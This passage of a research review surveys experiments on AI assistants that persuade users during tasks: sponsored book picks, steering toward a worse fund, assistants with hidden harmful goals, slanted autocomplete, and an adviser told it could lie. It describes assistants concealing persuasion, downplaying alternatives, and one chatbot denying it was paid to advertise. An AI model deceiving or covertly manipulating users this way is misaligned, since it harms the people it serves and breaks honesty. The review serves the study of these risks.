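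| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | The assistant argued for them, after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | The assistant argued for them under instructions to avoid suspicion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

To measure detection, the researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. The last column gives the average share of the named books that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who had noticed no bias. Most people noticed none. In the plain persuasion condition, only 22.3% reported any bias, but on average 80.1% of the books named by those who did were sponsored.

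The 35.1% figure for the disclosure condition is surprisingly low, since those participants had read a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them to their judgement of the assistant. For some participants, the wording of the question may be a simpler explanation. Someone who knows that a shop is openly promoting certain books may not call that a bias, so the figure probably understates how many people knew which books were sponsored.

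#### Chat alone made little difference

Participants chose a sponsored book 4.4 percentage points more often when they chatted with an assistant that only showed sponsored books first than when they used search (95% interval −3.9 to 12.7), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chat users also rated their experience more highly. This suggests that a pleasant and useful conversation is not enough to make people take whatever the assistant puts in front of them, though a moderate effect remains possible. Adding active persuasion raised the rate by a further 34.4 points.

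Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models' persuasiveness, not the conversational format, drives the effect. Their instructions to the models complicate this conclusion a little. In the placement condition, the assistant relied on the catalogue's descriptions. In the persuasion condition, it wrote a description or a reason for every book, and often linked the sponsored one to the tastes the participant had mentioned. Participants in the persuasion condition therefore received more personal advice as well as more persuasion, and the experiment can't show whether the arguments would have worked as well with less advice.

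#### Concealment weakened the persuasion

The researchers told the assistant never to mention sponsorship in either the plain or the concealed persuasion condition. In the concealed condition, they also told it to be subtle and to describe all the books at similar length. Detection was almost half lower in the concealed condition than in the plain one, but the share of participants choosing a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%.

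Compared with the placement-only chat, plain persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points and detection by 14.3 points. Concealed persuasion raised sponsored choices by 13.8 points and detection by 5.9 points. Concealment therefore reduced both increases by about 60%.

The concealed arguments were also weaker, so this result does not refute the idea that people are easier to persuade when they aren't thinking about a motive. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than descriptions of other books with plain persuasion, but only 29 words longer with concealment. Under concealment, the assistant also tailored its case to the participant's tastes less often. Differences of this kind statistically account for over 90% of the gap in persuasion between the two conditions. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the analysis can't establish which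 tactics caused participants' choices, but much of what made the persuasion noticeable also seems to have made it effective.

#### Neglected alternatives

How the assistant described the other books predicted participants' choices better than its praise for the sponsored one. The strongest predictor was attaching caveats and warnings to the other books, followed by describing them in flat, minimal language, and then by linking the sponsored book to the participant's tastes. Superlatives and emotional language, which the assistant used for nearly every sponsored book, had no detectable association with choice.

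Users may therefore need to scrutinise more than the recommendation itself. The traveller in Lisbon could read the case for the recommended insurer closely and find nothing wrong with it. The persuasion might lie in the assistant's remark that a rival "can be slow to respond", or in its single dull line about a cheaper policy. To notice it, she would have to compare how the assistant treated all the options, or find out about the alternatives elsewhere.

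#### What the choices reveal about scrutiny

A persuasion rate of 61% does not mean that 61% of participants were careless. Those who accepted the recommendation probably lost little, because the sponsored book was picked at random from five close matches in a catalogue of well-rated titles. The researchers also asked participants not to search the web for more information about the books, which kept outside information from affecting the comparison but ruled out the most obvious way to check the recommendation.

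The stakes were also low. After choosing, participants could keep the book or exchange it for a dollar, and only 30% to 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign of genuine conviction, since people pushed into a choice they didn't want would have taken the cash more often. That seems reasonable, although most people in every condition preferred the dollar. People may examine a product more carefully when they have to pay for it.

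### Choices with a wrong answer

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), at the University of Bayreuth, designed a choice in which one option was always worse, so that choosing it was a mistake, unlike choosing a sponsored novel that might be good. Participants set up a savings plan and decided how much to put into a fund that followed a virtual market index. They then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same index. Both providers charged a commission on every purchase and a percentage of the final value, but their fees differed.

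If *x* is the amount a participant pays in each period, *β* the commission and *α* the percentage fee, she ends up with (*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*) multiplied by a factor that depends only on the market. The market factor is the same for both providers, so one of them leaves her better off whether the market rises or falls. Economists call the other option dominated. Which provider is better depends on how much she invests. Let provider A have the lower commission and provider B the lower percentage fee. Then A is better whenever

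*x* < [*β*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *α*<sub>B</sub>) − *β*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *α*<sub>A</sub>)] / (*α*<sub>A</sub> − *α*<sub>B</sub>).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A charges a commission of 2 and a fee of 10%, while B charges a commission of 10 and a fee of 2%. The threshold is then 100, with A better below it and B better above it. Before the market factor is applied, someone who pays in 60 keeps 52.2 with A and 49 with B, and someone who pays in 200 keeps 178.2 with A and 186.2 with B. The arithmetic is easy once a person sees how to set it up, but the fees look like a trade-off, and participants could not tell at a glance which provider was better.

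A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini then gave advice. It was randomly instructed to promote either the better provider or the dominated one. Compared with participants who received no advice, the share choosing the better provider was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted it and 29.3 points lower when the chatbot promoted the other. Bad advice therefore influenced people about as much as good advice. The two figures don't precisely measure discernment, because the possible size of each effect depended partly on how many people chose correctly without advice. Still, investors who checked the fees carefully should have been much less swayed by the bad advice than by the good.

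The result strongly demonstrates that participants relied on the chatbot, but it is less clear why. Some may not have tried to check the advice, and others may have tried and failed. Participants over-relied on the chatbot only if they could have worked out the answer themselves.

In another condition, Greubel and colleagues presented the chatbot as a service of the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider. The researchers disclosed this interest, and it made no detectable difference to the chatbot's influence.

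One reason may be that the disclosure did not help anyone with the calculations. Someone who learns that her bank profits from a recommendation still doesn't know which fund costs less. She also couldn't improve her choice by doing the opposite of what the bank's chatbot advised, because the fund it promoted was chosen at random and was sometimes the better one. Even when disclosure gives users a reason to check the advice, they still need a manageable way to do so.

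Greubel and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human advisers who earned a commission. Good advice from the bank's chatbot raised correct choices by 9.9 points more than good advice from people without financial training, and its bad advice lowered them by 13.6 points more. Advisers who reported working in finance came closer to the chatbot's results but did not match them. The number of messages was similar for humans and the chatbot, but the chatbot tended to write longer replies. An analysis of the transcripts suggested that the chatbot argued more persuasively, but the persuasiveness scores came from GPT-5 mini, the same model that gave the chatbot's advice.

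#### Assistants with hidden goals

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that worked against the user in everyday decisions. The 233 participants faced either shopping decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping scenarios, the harmful options were a product that showed signs of being a scam, one that was over budget and one with a low initial price followed by subscription charges.

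Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the assistant, based on GPT-4o, tried to serve the user. A manipulative version had the hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and a third version had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics.

In the shopping decisions, participants shifted to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant, 59.6% with the version that had the list of tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral one. These figures are from the results section; the abstract gives 62.3% for the manipulative assistant and 35.8% for the neutral one, but the gap is large in both. In the emotional decisions, the rates for the three assistants were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, respectively.

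Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the shopping scenarios, 86.8% said so of the plain manipulative version and 78.9% of the version with tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Nobody asked participants directly about ulterior motives, but 13.2% of those who used the plain manipulative version and 28.9% of those who used the version with tactics mentioned signs of them. The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective, though the percentages represent few people because Sabour and colleagues divided the participants among six groups.

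This experiment comes closer than the book study to measuring harm, because the wrong options were worse for the user described in the scenario. But the scenarios were hypothetical and the researchers had written the user's request in advance, so participants weren't spending their own money or trying to get anything done. The assistants also had information about each participant's personality, which a real assistant might have to infer. Many harmful shifts also occurred with the neutral assistant, so hidden goals account for only part of the total.

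### Advertisements inside everyday tasks

In the experiments described so far, participants had asked for advice about the kind of thing that the assistant promoted. In the Lisbon case, however, the traveller asked for an itinerary and the assistant argued for insurance. An early experiment in *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024; later titled *Ads that Talk Back*) is more like the Lisbon case. The researchers built a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers and gave it to 179 people who thought they were assessing its personality.

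Participants used a chatbot to write something such as a story, organise something such as a meal plan, and draft a work document such as a cover letter. The researchers suggested about two minutes for each of these tasks. Participants then did a task of their own choosing and had a few minutes of free use. One group saw no advertisements, another saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw a "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained an advertisement. Half of each group used GPT-3.5 and the rest used the more capable GPT-4o.

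The chatbot advertised products an average of nearly eight times per conversation. In the conditions with advertisements, between two thirds and seven eighths of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought the assistant had brought up an entertainment brand because it suited the story they were writing. Others assumed it had recommended well-known learning sites because they were popular and reliable. About half of the participants shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked on it.

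Participants rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful when the answers contained unlabelled advertisements than when they contained none. Tang and colleagues think that some participants mistook the advertising links for references. If so, those participants failed to scrutinise the advertisements and treated them as evidence that the answers were well sourced. The groups contained only about 30 people for each model, so small differences in ratings deserve little weight.

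Users who noticed the advertisements often questioned the chatbot about them. About 18 asked it questions related to the advertising, and many asked it to leave the products out. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Such questions count as scrutiny but not verification.

Participants found the advertisements most intrusive in writing tasks. One said that product links were useful in advice on cleaning a bathroom but had no place in a cover letter. In another participant's cover letter, the chatbot had the applicant praise the design service Canva. An applicant who did not read the letter closely might have sent this advertisement to an employer.

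These observations fit the idea that people miss persuasion when it comes with useful help, but the experiment doesn't test it. Nobody saw the same advertisements outside a task, so the experiment can't show how many people would have missed them there. It also measured perceptions rather than purchases. In later studies, Salvi and colleagues gave participants a real choice of book, and Greubel and colleagues gave them a choice with an objectively better answer, but both went back to having the assistant promote what the user was already choosing.

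#### Advertising in current assistants

Tang and colleagues modelled their chatbot on advertising in commercial chatbots. By 2024, Microsoft had shown advertisements in Bing Chat, and Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe used people's chat histories to personalise advertising. The book study notes that Google added advertisements to its AI search summaries in 2024 and that OpenAI announced in 2026 that it was testing them in ChatGPT.

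These developments make embedded persuasion commercially plausible, but the experiments don't measure the effect of the advertisements that companies now show. An advertisement in a separate box beside an answer is more like the book study's placement condition, where influence was small, than like an assistant that argues for a sponsor. Salvi and colleagues similarly note that people can scroll past a conventional sponsored result, while in a conversation the model that answers the question can also do the selling. The 61% figure shows what a model can achieve when it is instructed to persuade hard, so it would be a poor estimate of how often people buy what they see advertised in ChatGPT.

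### Why disclosure worked against a campaign chatbot

A warning and labels barely reduced persuasion in the book study, and the bank's disclosed interest made no detectable difference in the fund study. A disclosure experiment from August 2026 had a very different result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

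One group saw no disclosure, and their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A second group saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI, and their support rose by 13.1 points. This similarity is to be expected, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. A third group saw the same notice with an explanation of what the chatbot was trying to do, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

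The disclosures in the book study and the campaign study differed in several ways at once.

| | Book study | Campaign study |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A warning in advance, then labels beside the promoted books | A card in advance, on screen for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout |
| Wording | The chatbot would promote some products; "Sponsored" | The chatbot's goal, the position it would argue for, its methods and its instructions, including the one to hide its goal |
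| Topic | Which e-book to read | A policy issue |
| Task | Pick a book with the assistant's help | Talk for two to six turns, with nothing to complete |
| Outcome | The book chosen | Change in reported attitude |
| Effect of disclosure | From 61.2% to 55.5%, not significant | From 13.1 to 6.3 points |

Timing probably explains little, because both studies warned people beforehand and reminded them during the conversation. The wording is a more likely explanation. The "Sponsored" label marks a book's status without revealing that the assistant is playing down the other four, while the campaign card plainly disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion and hide that goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can attribute their result to this extra information with some confidence, because the AI notice had the same timing and prominence but no effect. They can't tell which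 part of the information mattered, and the instruction to hide the goal may have offended people more than the goal itself.

The book study also provides some evidence that wording matters. After the experiment, the researchers explained its purpose, identified the sponsored books and let participants reconsider whether to keep their book or take the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions. It fell just as much among people who had seen the "Sponsored" labels throughout, so they evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

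The task may matter as much as the wording. A participant who distrusts a campaign chatbot can keep her opinion without effort, but one who distrusts a shopping assistant still needs to choose a book, and most of what she knows about the alternatives comes from that assistant. She had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, so accepting the sponsored one could be sensible even if she discounted the praise. The models also occasionally used the disclosure to promote the book by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

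Topic is one possible explanation, since research on forewarning suggested that a warning has more effect when people have a belief to defend. They may have one about a policy but rarely about an unfamiliar novel. Participants who had opposed the policy beforehand did argue back more. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the disclosure's effect depended on prior support, which counts against this explanation.

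The two results may also be closer than they appear. In the book study, disclosure removed 5.7 of the 34.4 points that active persuasion had added, or about a sixth. The uncertainty range runs from a 15.2-point reduction (44% of the effect) to a slight increase. In the campaign study, explaining the chatbot's intent removed about half of the effect, with an uncertainty range of roughly a third to 70%. A true reduction of about 40% would be compatible with both studies. The comparison is rough because a choice of book and a change of attitude are different outcomes. Salvi and colleagues also ran the condition with disclosure about two weeks after the one without it.

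#### Greater resistance or better judgement

The campaign study included more direct questions about scrutiny than most studies do. Participants who knew the chatbot's intent agreed more strongly, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, that they had looked for flaws in its arguments and thought of opposing information. They were also more aware that someone had tried to persuade them (persuasion knowledge). They found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but were not significantly angrier. They did not cut the conversation short, and wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure.

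These results fit the explanation that a hidden motive lowers scrutiny, but the study has two limitations. First, participants reported their counterarguing after reporting their attitudes, so some may have described their thinking to match their answers. Second, the chatbot was always instructed to use strong evidence. Without a version that argued badly, the experiment can't show whether the disclosure made people better at judging arguments or just more reluctant to agree.

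#### Preparing users in advance

Another way to protect people is to teach them about language models before they use one. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an interactive tutorial in which they played a model during training, while others watched a video about the history of AI. The tutorial included examples of how models produce persuasive and manipulative text. Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three persuasive assistants. One asked for a charitable donation, another tried to get money out of them by any means, and a third helped them book a hotel in New York and listed some hotels as "Featured".

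The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% across the three scenarios, though this was barely statistically significant. The hotel scenario is the most relevant to embedded persuasion because participants had a budget, a length of stay and a choice to make. Those who had taken the tutorial spent about a third longer with the hotel assistant and rated it as more truthful than other participants did, so they don't seem to have become generally distrustful. The extra time might reflect closer scrutiny, but Fan and colleagues did not measure how people used it. For the hotel scenario alone, the fall in persuasion was only descriptive.

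### No direct test of interleaving

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by keeping a persuasive passage identical while varying the amount of real help around it. None seems to have given users a second task while an assistant tried to persuade them, either. The studies above show that assistants can change people's choices during a task and that many users don't notice, but they can't show that the task was the reason, because each design either changes several factors at once or holds the relevant one constant.

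In the book and fund studies, the help and the persuasion were largely the same text. When the assistant explained why a thriller would suit someone who liked spy novels, it was both answering the participant's request and promoting a sponsor. Removing the persuasion would have removed much of the help, whereas the traveller's assistant could leave out the insurer and still produce a complete itinerary.

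That overlap could increase or reduce scrutiny. Someone choosing a book has more reason to think about the book she is offered than the traveller has to think about insurance, but she also depends on the assistant for the decision itself. Tang and colleagues placed advertisements in tasks less closely related to the products, and theirs is the only study here that came close to interleaving. However, their control group received help without advertisements, so the study lacks the needed comparison with people who received the advertisements without help.

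None of the experiments measured task load, or varied difficulty or time pressure to test their effect on scrutiny. Choosing one of five books in a session of about 11 minutes is not very demanding, while comparing two fee structures may be. The large effects in the fund study could therefore be due to a lack of mental capacity, trust in a competent-sounding adviser, or the fact that many people can't do the calculation, since any of these would lead participants to follow the chatbot's recommendation of the dominated fund.

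The assistants also adapted to each participant. A participant who described her tastes in detail gave the model more information, and may have received a better recommendation and a stronger sales pitch as a result. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that features of a conversation could lead both to more persuasive tactics and to greater susceptibility. Engaged users may therefore look easier to persuade either because they read less critically or because their engagement led the assistant to make better arguments.

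## Experiments with writing assistants that favour one opinion

Some writing assistants suggest endings for people's sentences. When the writer pauses, grey text appears after the cursor, and she can accept it with a key or keep typing. If the suggestions favour one side of an argument, the same words serve as both help and persuasion, and she sees them while she is composing.

The writer is probably holding a half-formed sentence in memory when a suggestion appears, which is close to the kind of load the capacity explanation requires. She is also writing about the topic on which the assistant takes sides, so if she examines its suggestions poorly, the cause is unlikely to be a lack of interest in a side issue.

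### An essay on social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, one had an assistant that argued social media is good, and one had an assistant that argued it is bad.

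The assistants ran on GPT-3 with a hidden instruction to take one side. A suggestion began to appear letter by letter about a second and a half after a writer paused. In early trials, the model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. Independent judges rated 86% of the full sentences the model suggested as supporting the intended view.

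The judges also rated the essays, and found that in the group without an assistant, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Compared with that group, participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Few participants with an assistant accepted suggestions throughout. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggested text, and about a quarter of these participants accepted no suggestions.

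In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the opposite direction. The essays shifted by about 0.5, so much of what the assistants added to the writing seems not to have affected the writers' opinions. Help in general can't explain the opposite shifts, because both assistants gave the same kind of help.

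As with product promotion, few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said its suggestions were not "balanced and reasonable". Someone could notice the slant and still find the suggestions reasonable, so these figures may understate how many people noticed it. Participants also reported their original opinions only at the end, after the assistant had slightly influenced their answers, so it may have persuaded some of those counted as agreeing with it.

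Jakesch and colleagues considered whether participants had accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. The assistants shifted the essays of people who took less than 160 seconds by 0.38 on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to +1 (good), and the essays of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. The researchers conclude that convenience contributed to the effect but doesn't explain all of it. However, writing time is a poor measure of care here, because accepting suggestions saves time. The fast writers may have examined the suggestions less carefully or simply used more of them.

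### Autocomplete compared with a list of arguments

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several researchers from the social media study, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) reports their results and interviews Williams-Ceci in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Those who used autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer on a five-point scale to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. Autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list.

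The comparison with the list is the closest these studies come to the missing experiment on embedded persuasion. Participants saw similar arguments either as autocomplete suggestions during the task or as a plain-text list before it. The arguments were not identical, because autocomplete continued whatever the participant had typed. Autocomplete also spread the arguments over the whole session and put each one where the participant was already looking, whereas a participant could skim the list and forget it. How the arguments were presented evidently mattered, but the comparison can't show which of these differences was responsible.

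The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who had given their opinions weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 suggested text with a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side, but the control group's did not. The earlier survey avoids the problem with the retrospective question in the social media study, and the use of four topics makes it less likely that the effect is specific to one issue. Neither experiment followed participants long enough to show whether the shift lasts.

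In the first experiment, the roughly 30% of assisted writers who accepted no suggested words also shifted towards the assistant's position. They were not a random group, because people chose whether to accept suggestions, but this self-selection is unlikely to explain the shift. In the social media study, writers accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. If the same was true in the first experiment, the writers who accepted nothing would have included a larger share of opponents of testing than the control group, and their average opinion should have been further from the assistant's position.

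### From forming ideas to judging suggestions

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied what people do when these suggestions appear. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while replaying their sessions. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the social media experiment, so these figures add detail to that experiment but don't independently replicate it.

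Theories of writing usually assume that writers first search their memory for ideas and then put them into words. According to the interviews, the suggestions often interrupted this search. One participant said he had stopped thinking about what he was writing because he was reading the suggested sentence. Another said that reading a suggestion and deciding whether she agreed took less effort than thinking of something herself. Writers then adapted the suggestions they accepted, adding examples from their own lives or changing the wording, but usually kept the main idea.

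In what Bhat and colleagues call "reactive writing", the writer shifts from considering what she thinks about the topic to considering whether she agrees with the suggestion. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong" and he regarded these as real problems.

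The writer scrutinised the suggestions by judging whether each one was true, but he didn't ask whether together they gave a fair picture. True statements can add up to a one-sided essay. To notice that, a writer has to think of the arguments the assistant leaves out, and the interruptions make this harder.

Some participants also judged individual suggestions less carefully as they went on. One read them in full until about the fourth sentence, then began accepting them as soon as they appeared. Others became more resistant. One noticed that the suggestions were consistently positive and wrote against them, though in doing so she still took some of her topics from the assistant.

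The suggestions took up writers' attention, according to the session records. Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than those who wrote alone. Suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of an average session of just over four minutes. Bhat and colleagues estimate that writers spent at least 37 to 42 seconds of this time evaluating the suggestions, beyond the pauses they would have taken anyway.

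The odds that a topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high if the assistant had suggested it at least once. They were 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only text that participants had typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the suggestions' influence, because the model continued what a writer had already typed, so someone who began a sentence about addiction was likely to receive a suggestion about addiction. The difference between the two assistants is better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. Writers with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

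### Why warnings had little effect

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the warnings didn't "reliably" reduce the shift. Hers is the safer conclusion, because the 1,097 participants were divided among several conditions, so the experiment could have missed a modest reduction.

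Warnings have worked better elsewhere, including in the campaign study. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had three turns to talk people out of an economic misconception and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. In the three classification experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings generally made people less likely to copy an AI's errors. In the third, however, warned participants still followed wrong suggestions while the AI was assisting them, and the warning helped only later, when they classified items alone.

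A likely reason for the difference is that writers were checking whether they agreed with each suggestion. A warning that the assistant is biased doesn't make any particular sentence false, so the participant who accepted critical suggestions because they weren't wrong could have accepted them even after a warning. In a conversation, a user can also discount a claim because it came from the chatbot, but a writer who has accepted a suggested sentence, shortened it and added an example from her own life may no longer think of it as the assistant's.

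People can accept slanted text even when nothing interrupts them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI model then wrote another version from each participant's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating of the proposal. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but participants edited it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Separate readers judged that the AI versions made the writers seem more extreme, which most writers had said they did not want.

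In a follow-up with 669 writers, pop-up disclaimers about such distortions did not change how often people edited the AI's paragraphs or how often they preferred them. These writers had worked out their views before they saw the AI's text, so interrupted thinking can't be the only reason people accept it. The model also exaggerated each writer's own position instead of arguing for a fixed side, and people may find an exaggerated version of their own view especially easy to approve.

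Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside the biased suggestions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a related tool that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the AI's suggestion. Participants who thought aloud while using it said it helped them monitor how much they were reusing and decide when to paraphrase. But paraphrasing may do little to protect a writer's opinions. In the *Reactive Writers* interviews, people who reworded suggestions usually kept the ideas, so a writer could make her text less similar to the suggestion without reconsidering its argument.

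### Counterarguing, self-persuasion and exposure

The shift in opinion has at least three possible explanations. Participants may have learned arguments they hadn't considered, as they would from an article. They may have argued back less because they were occupied with writing and with reading the suggestions. Or they may have persuaded themselves by writing in favour of a position, which psychologists call self-persuasion. The table compares the results with what each explanation implies on its own.

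| Comparison | New arguments | Less counterarguing | Self-persuasion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted assistant or no assistant | Shift | Shift | Shift | Shift |
| Autocomplete or a list read beforehand | Similar shifts | Larger shift with autocomplete | Larger shift if autocomplete changes the essay more | Larger shift with autocomplete |
| Writers who accept no suggested text | Shift | Shift | Shift only if the suggestions still influence the essay | Shift |
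| Warning about bias | Smaller shift if people discount the source | Smaller shift if writers have attention to spare | Little change unless the essay changes | No reliable reduction |

The comparison with the list suggests that new arguments aren't the whole explanation, though autocomplete may have made people read more of them. Research on chatbots has produced mixed results on whether interaction itself makes arguments more persuasive. Argyle et al. (2025) found that interacting with an AI was not much more persuasive than reading a single generic message. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a large experiment in which conversation was substantially more persuasive than static text.

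Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that new arguments explain the whole effect. If the assistant had gradually convinced people, they would expect its influence to grow over the course of an essay, but it was present from the first sentence and stayed about the same. This evidence is weak because the first sentence could already contain text the assistant suggested, so a slanted opening doesn't show what its writer believed.

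None of the comparisons separates reduced counterarguing from self-persuasion. The researchers did not vary how busy the writers were or compare strong suggestions with weak ones. The interviews offer some evidence of reduced counterarguing, since one participant said the suggestions led her to think less about the benefits of social media. But the suggestions prompted others to argue back, so co-writing doesn't suppress objections in everyone.

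The writers who accepted no suggested text may still have persuaded themselves, because they wrote essays and the suggestions may have influenced their choice of topics. Testing this would require checking whether their essays had moved towards the assistant's side. The experiments had no group that watched the suggestions appear without writing anything, which would have made a cleaner comparison.

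Self-persuasion could work in several ways, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to distinguish them. A writer may adjust her opinion to reduce the discomfort of having written something she doesn't believe (cognitive dissonance). She may infer her opinion from what she has written, as she might infer someone else's (self-perception). Or writing for one side may make that side's arguments easier to recall when she later answers a survey (biased scanning). Biased scanning could also affect someone who rejected every suggestion.

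Researchers who study dissonance often ask people to write against their own views while making them feel free to refuse. Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018), in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, did this with groups of 44 and 106 people. Attitudes tended to change more among people who reported more positive feelings about writing the essay, and less among those who reported more negative feelings. A writing assistant may create similar conditions without anyone intending it. In the *Reactive Writers* interviews, participants felt in control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion, and some enjoyed the help.

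Whether more thought would protect people depends on which explanation is right. If writers are too busy to argue back, a slower pace or fewer interruptions should help. But if they persuade themselves, extra effort spent supporting the assistant's point could persuade them further. Suppose the Lisbon traveller asks the assistant to help her write to a friend about the trip, and it completes a sentence with praise for the insurer. With more time, she might look up the policy, or she might add the story of a cancelled flight and end up more convinced.

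## Experiments on whether past helpfulness makes users easier to persuade

After an AI assistant finds a user good flights, she may be more willing to accept the insurance it recommends next. To test this, an experimenter has to vary the quality of the earlier help and keep the assistant's later argument the same across groups. Jones and colleagues did this in four experiments, though with quiz questions instead of everyday tasks.

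### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. It goes down, and only 19% of people in a preliminary test answered correctly. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and gave a new answer after each conversation.

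In Experiment 1, the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer, allowed it to lie, and asked it to build rapport. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with one group (the helpful adviser), half the time with a second group (mixed), and never with a third (unhelpful). The correct answer appeared on screen after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, whether or not that answer was right.

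An accurate adviser might also win people over simply by agreeing with them. To prevent this, the researchers chose four questions for each participant's first four conversations: two she had answered confidently and correctly, and two she had answered confidently but incorrectly. Every adviser therefore agreed with her twice and disagreed twice, whatever its accuracy.

Among the 123 students in Experiment 1, the helpful adviser's fifth attempt at persuasion succeeded 95% of the time, the mixed adviser's 80% and the unhelpful adviser's 61%. Some students would have changed their answer anyway, because they were very unsure about the fifth question. The researchers assumed that a student with confidence *c*, from 0 to 1, switches by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2, which is half the time with no confidence and never with complete certainty. This chance rate averaged about 40%. The unhelpful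 adviser still exceeded it, although its students had just seen it get four answers wrong in a row.

The gap between 95% and 61% is statistically clear, but the evidence that the mixed adviser differed from the other two is weaker. The helpful adviser also kept its influence when it stopped being accurate. It argued for a wrong answer in 24 of the fifth conversations and succeeded in 96% of them.

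### The same conversations without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students but never showed them the correct answers. The adviser's record then made no difference, and the fifth attempt succeeded about 90% of the time in all three groups.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, so differences between two separate groups of students could not explain the result. It also made persuasion much harder. Each student's last question was now the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Students who gave in were abandoning a correct answer they had been almost sure of, which is a fairly clear case of over-reliance.

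The table shows how often the fifth attempt succeeded in each experiment. A dash means that the experiment had no such group.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Right 4 times out of 4 | Right twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
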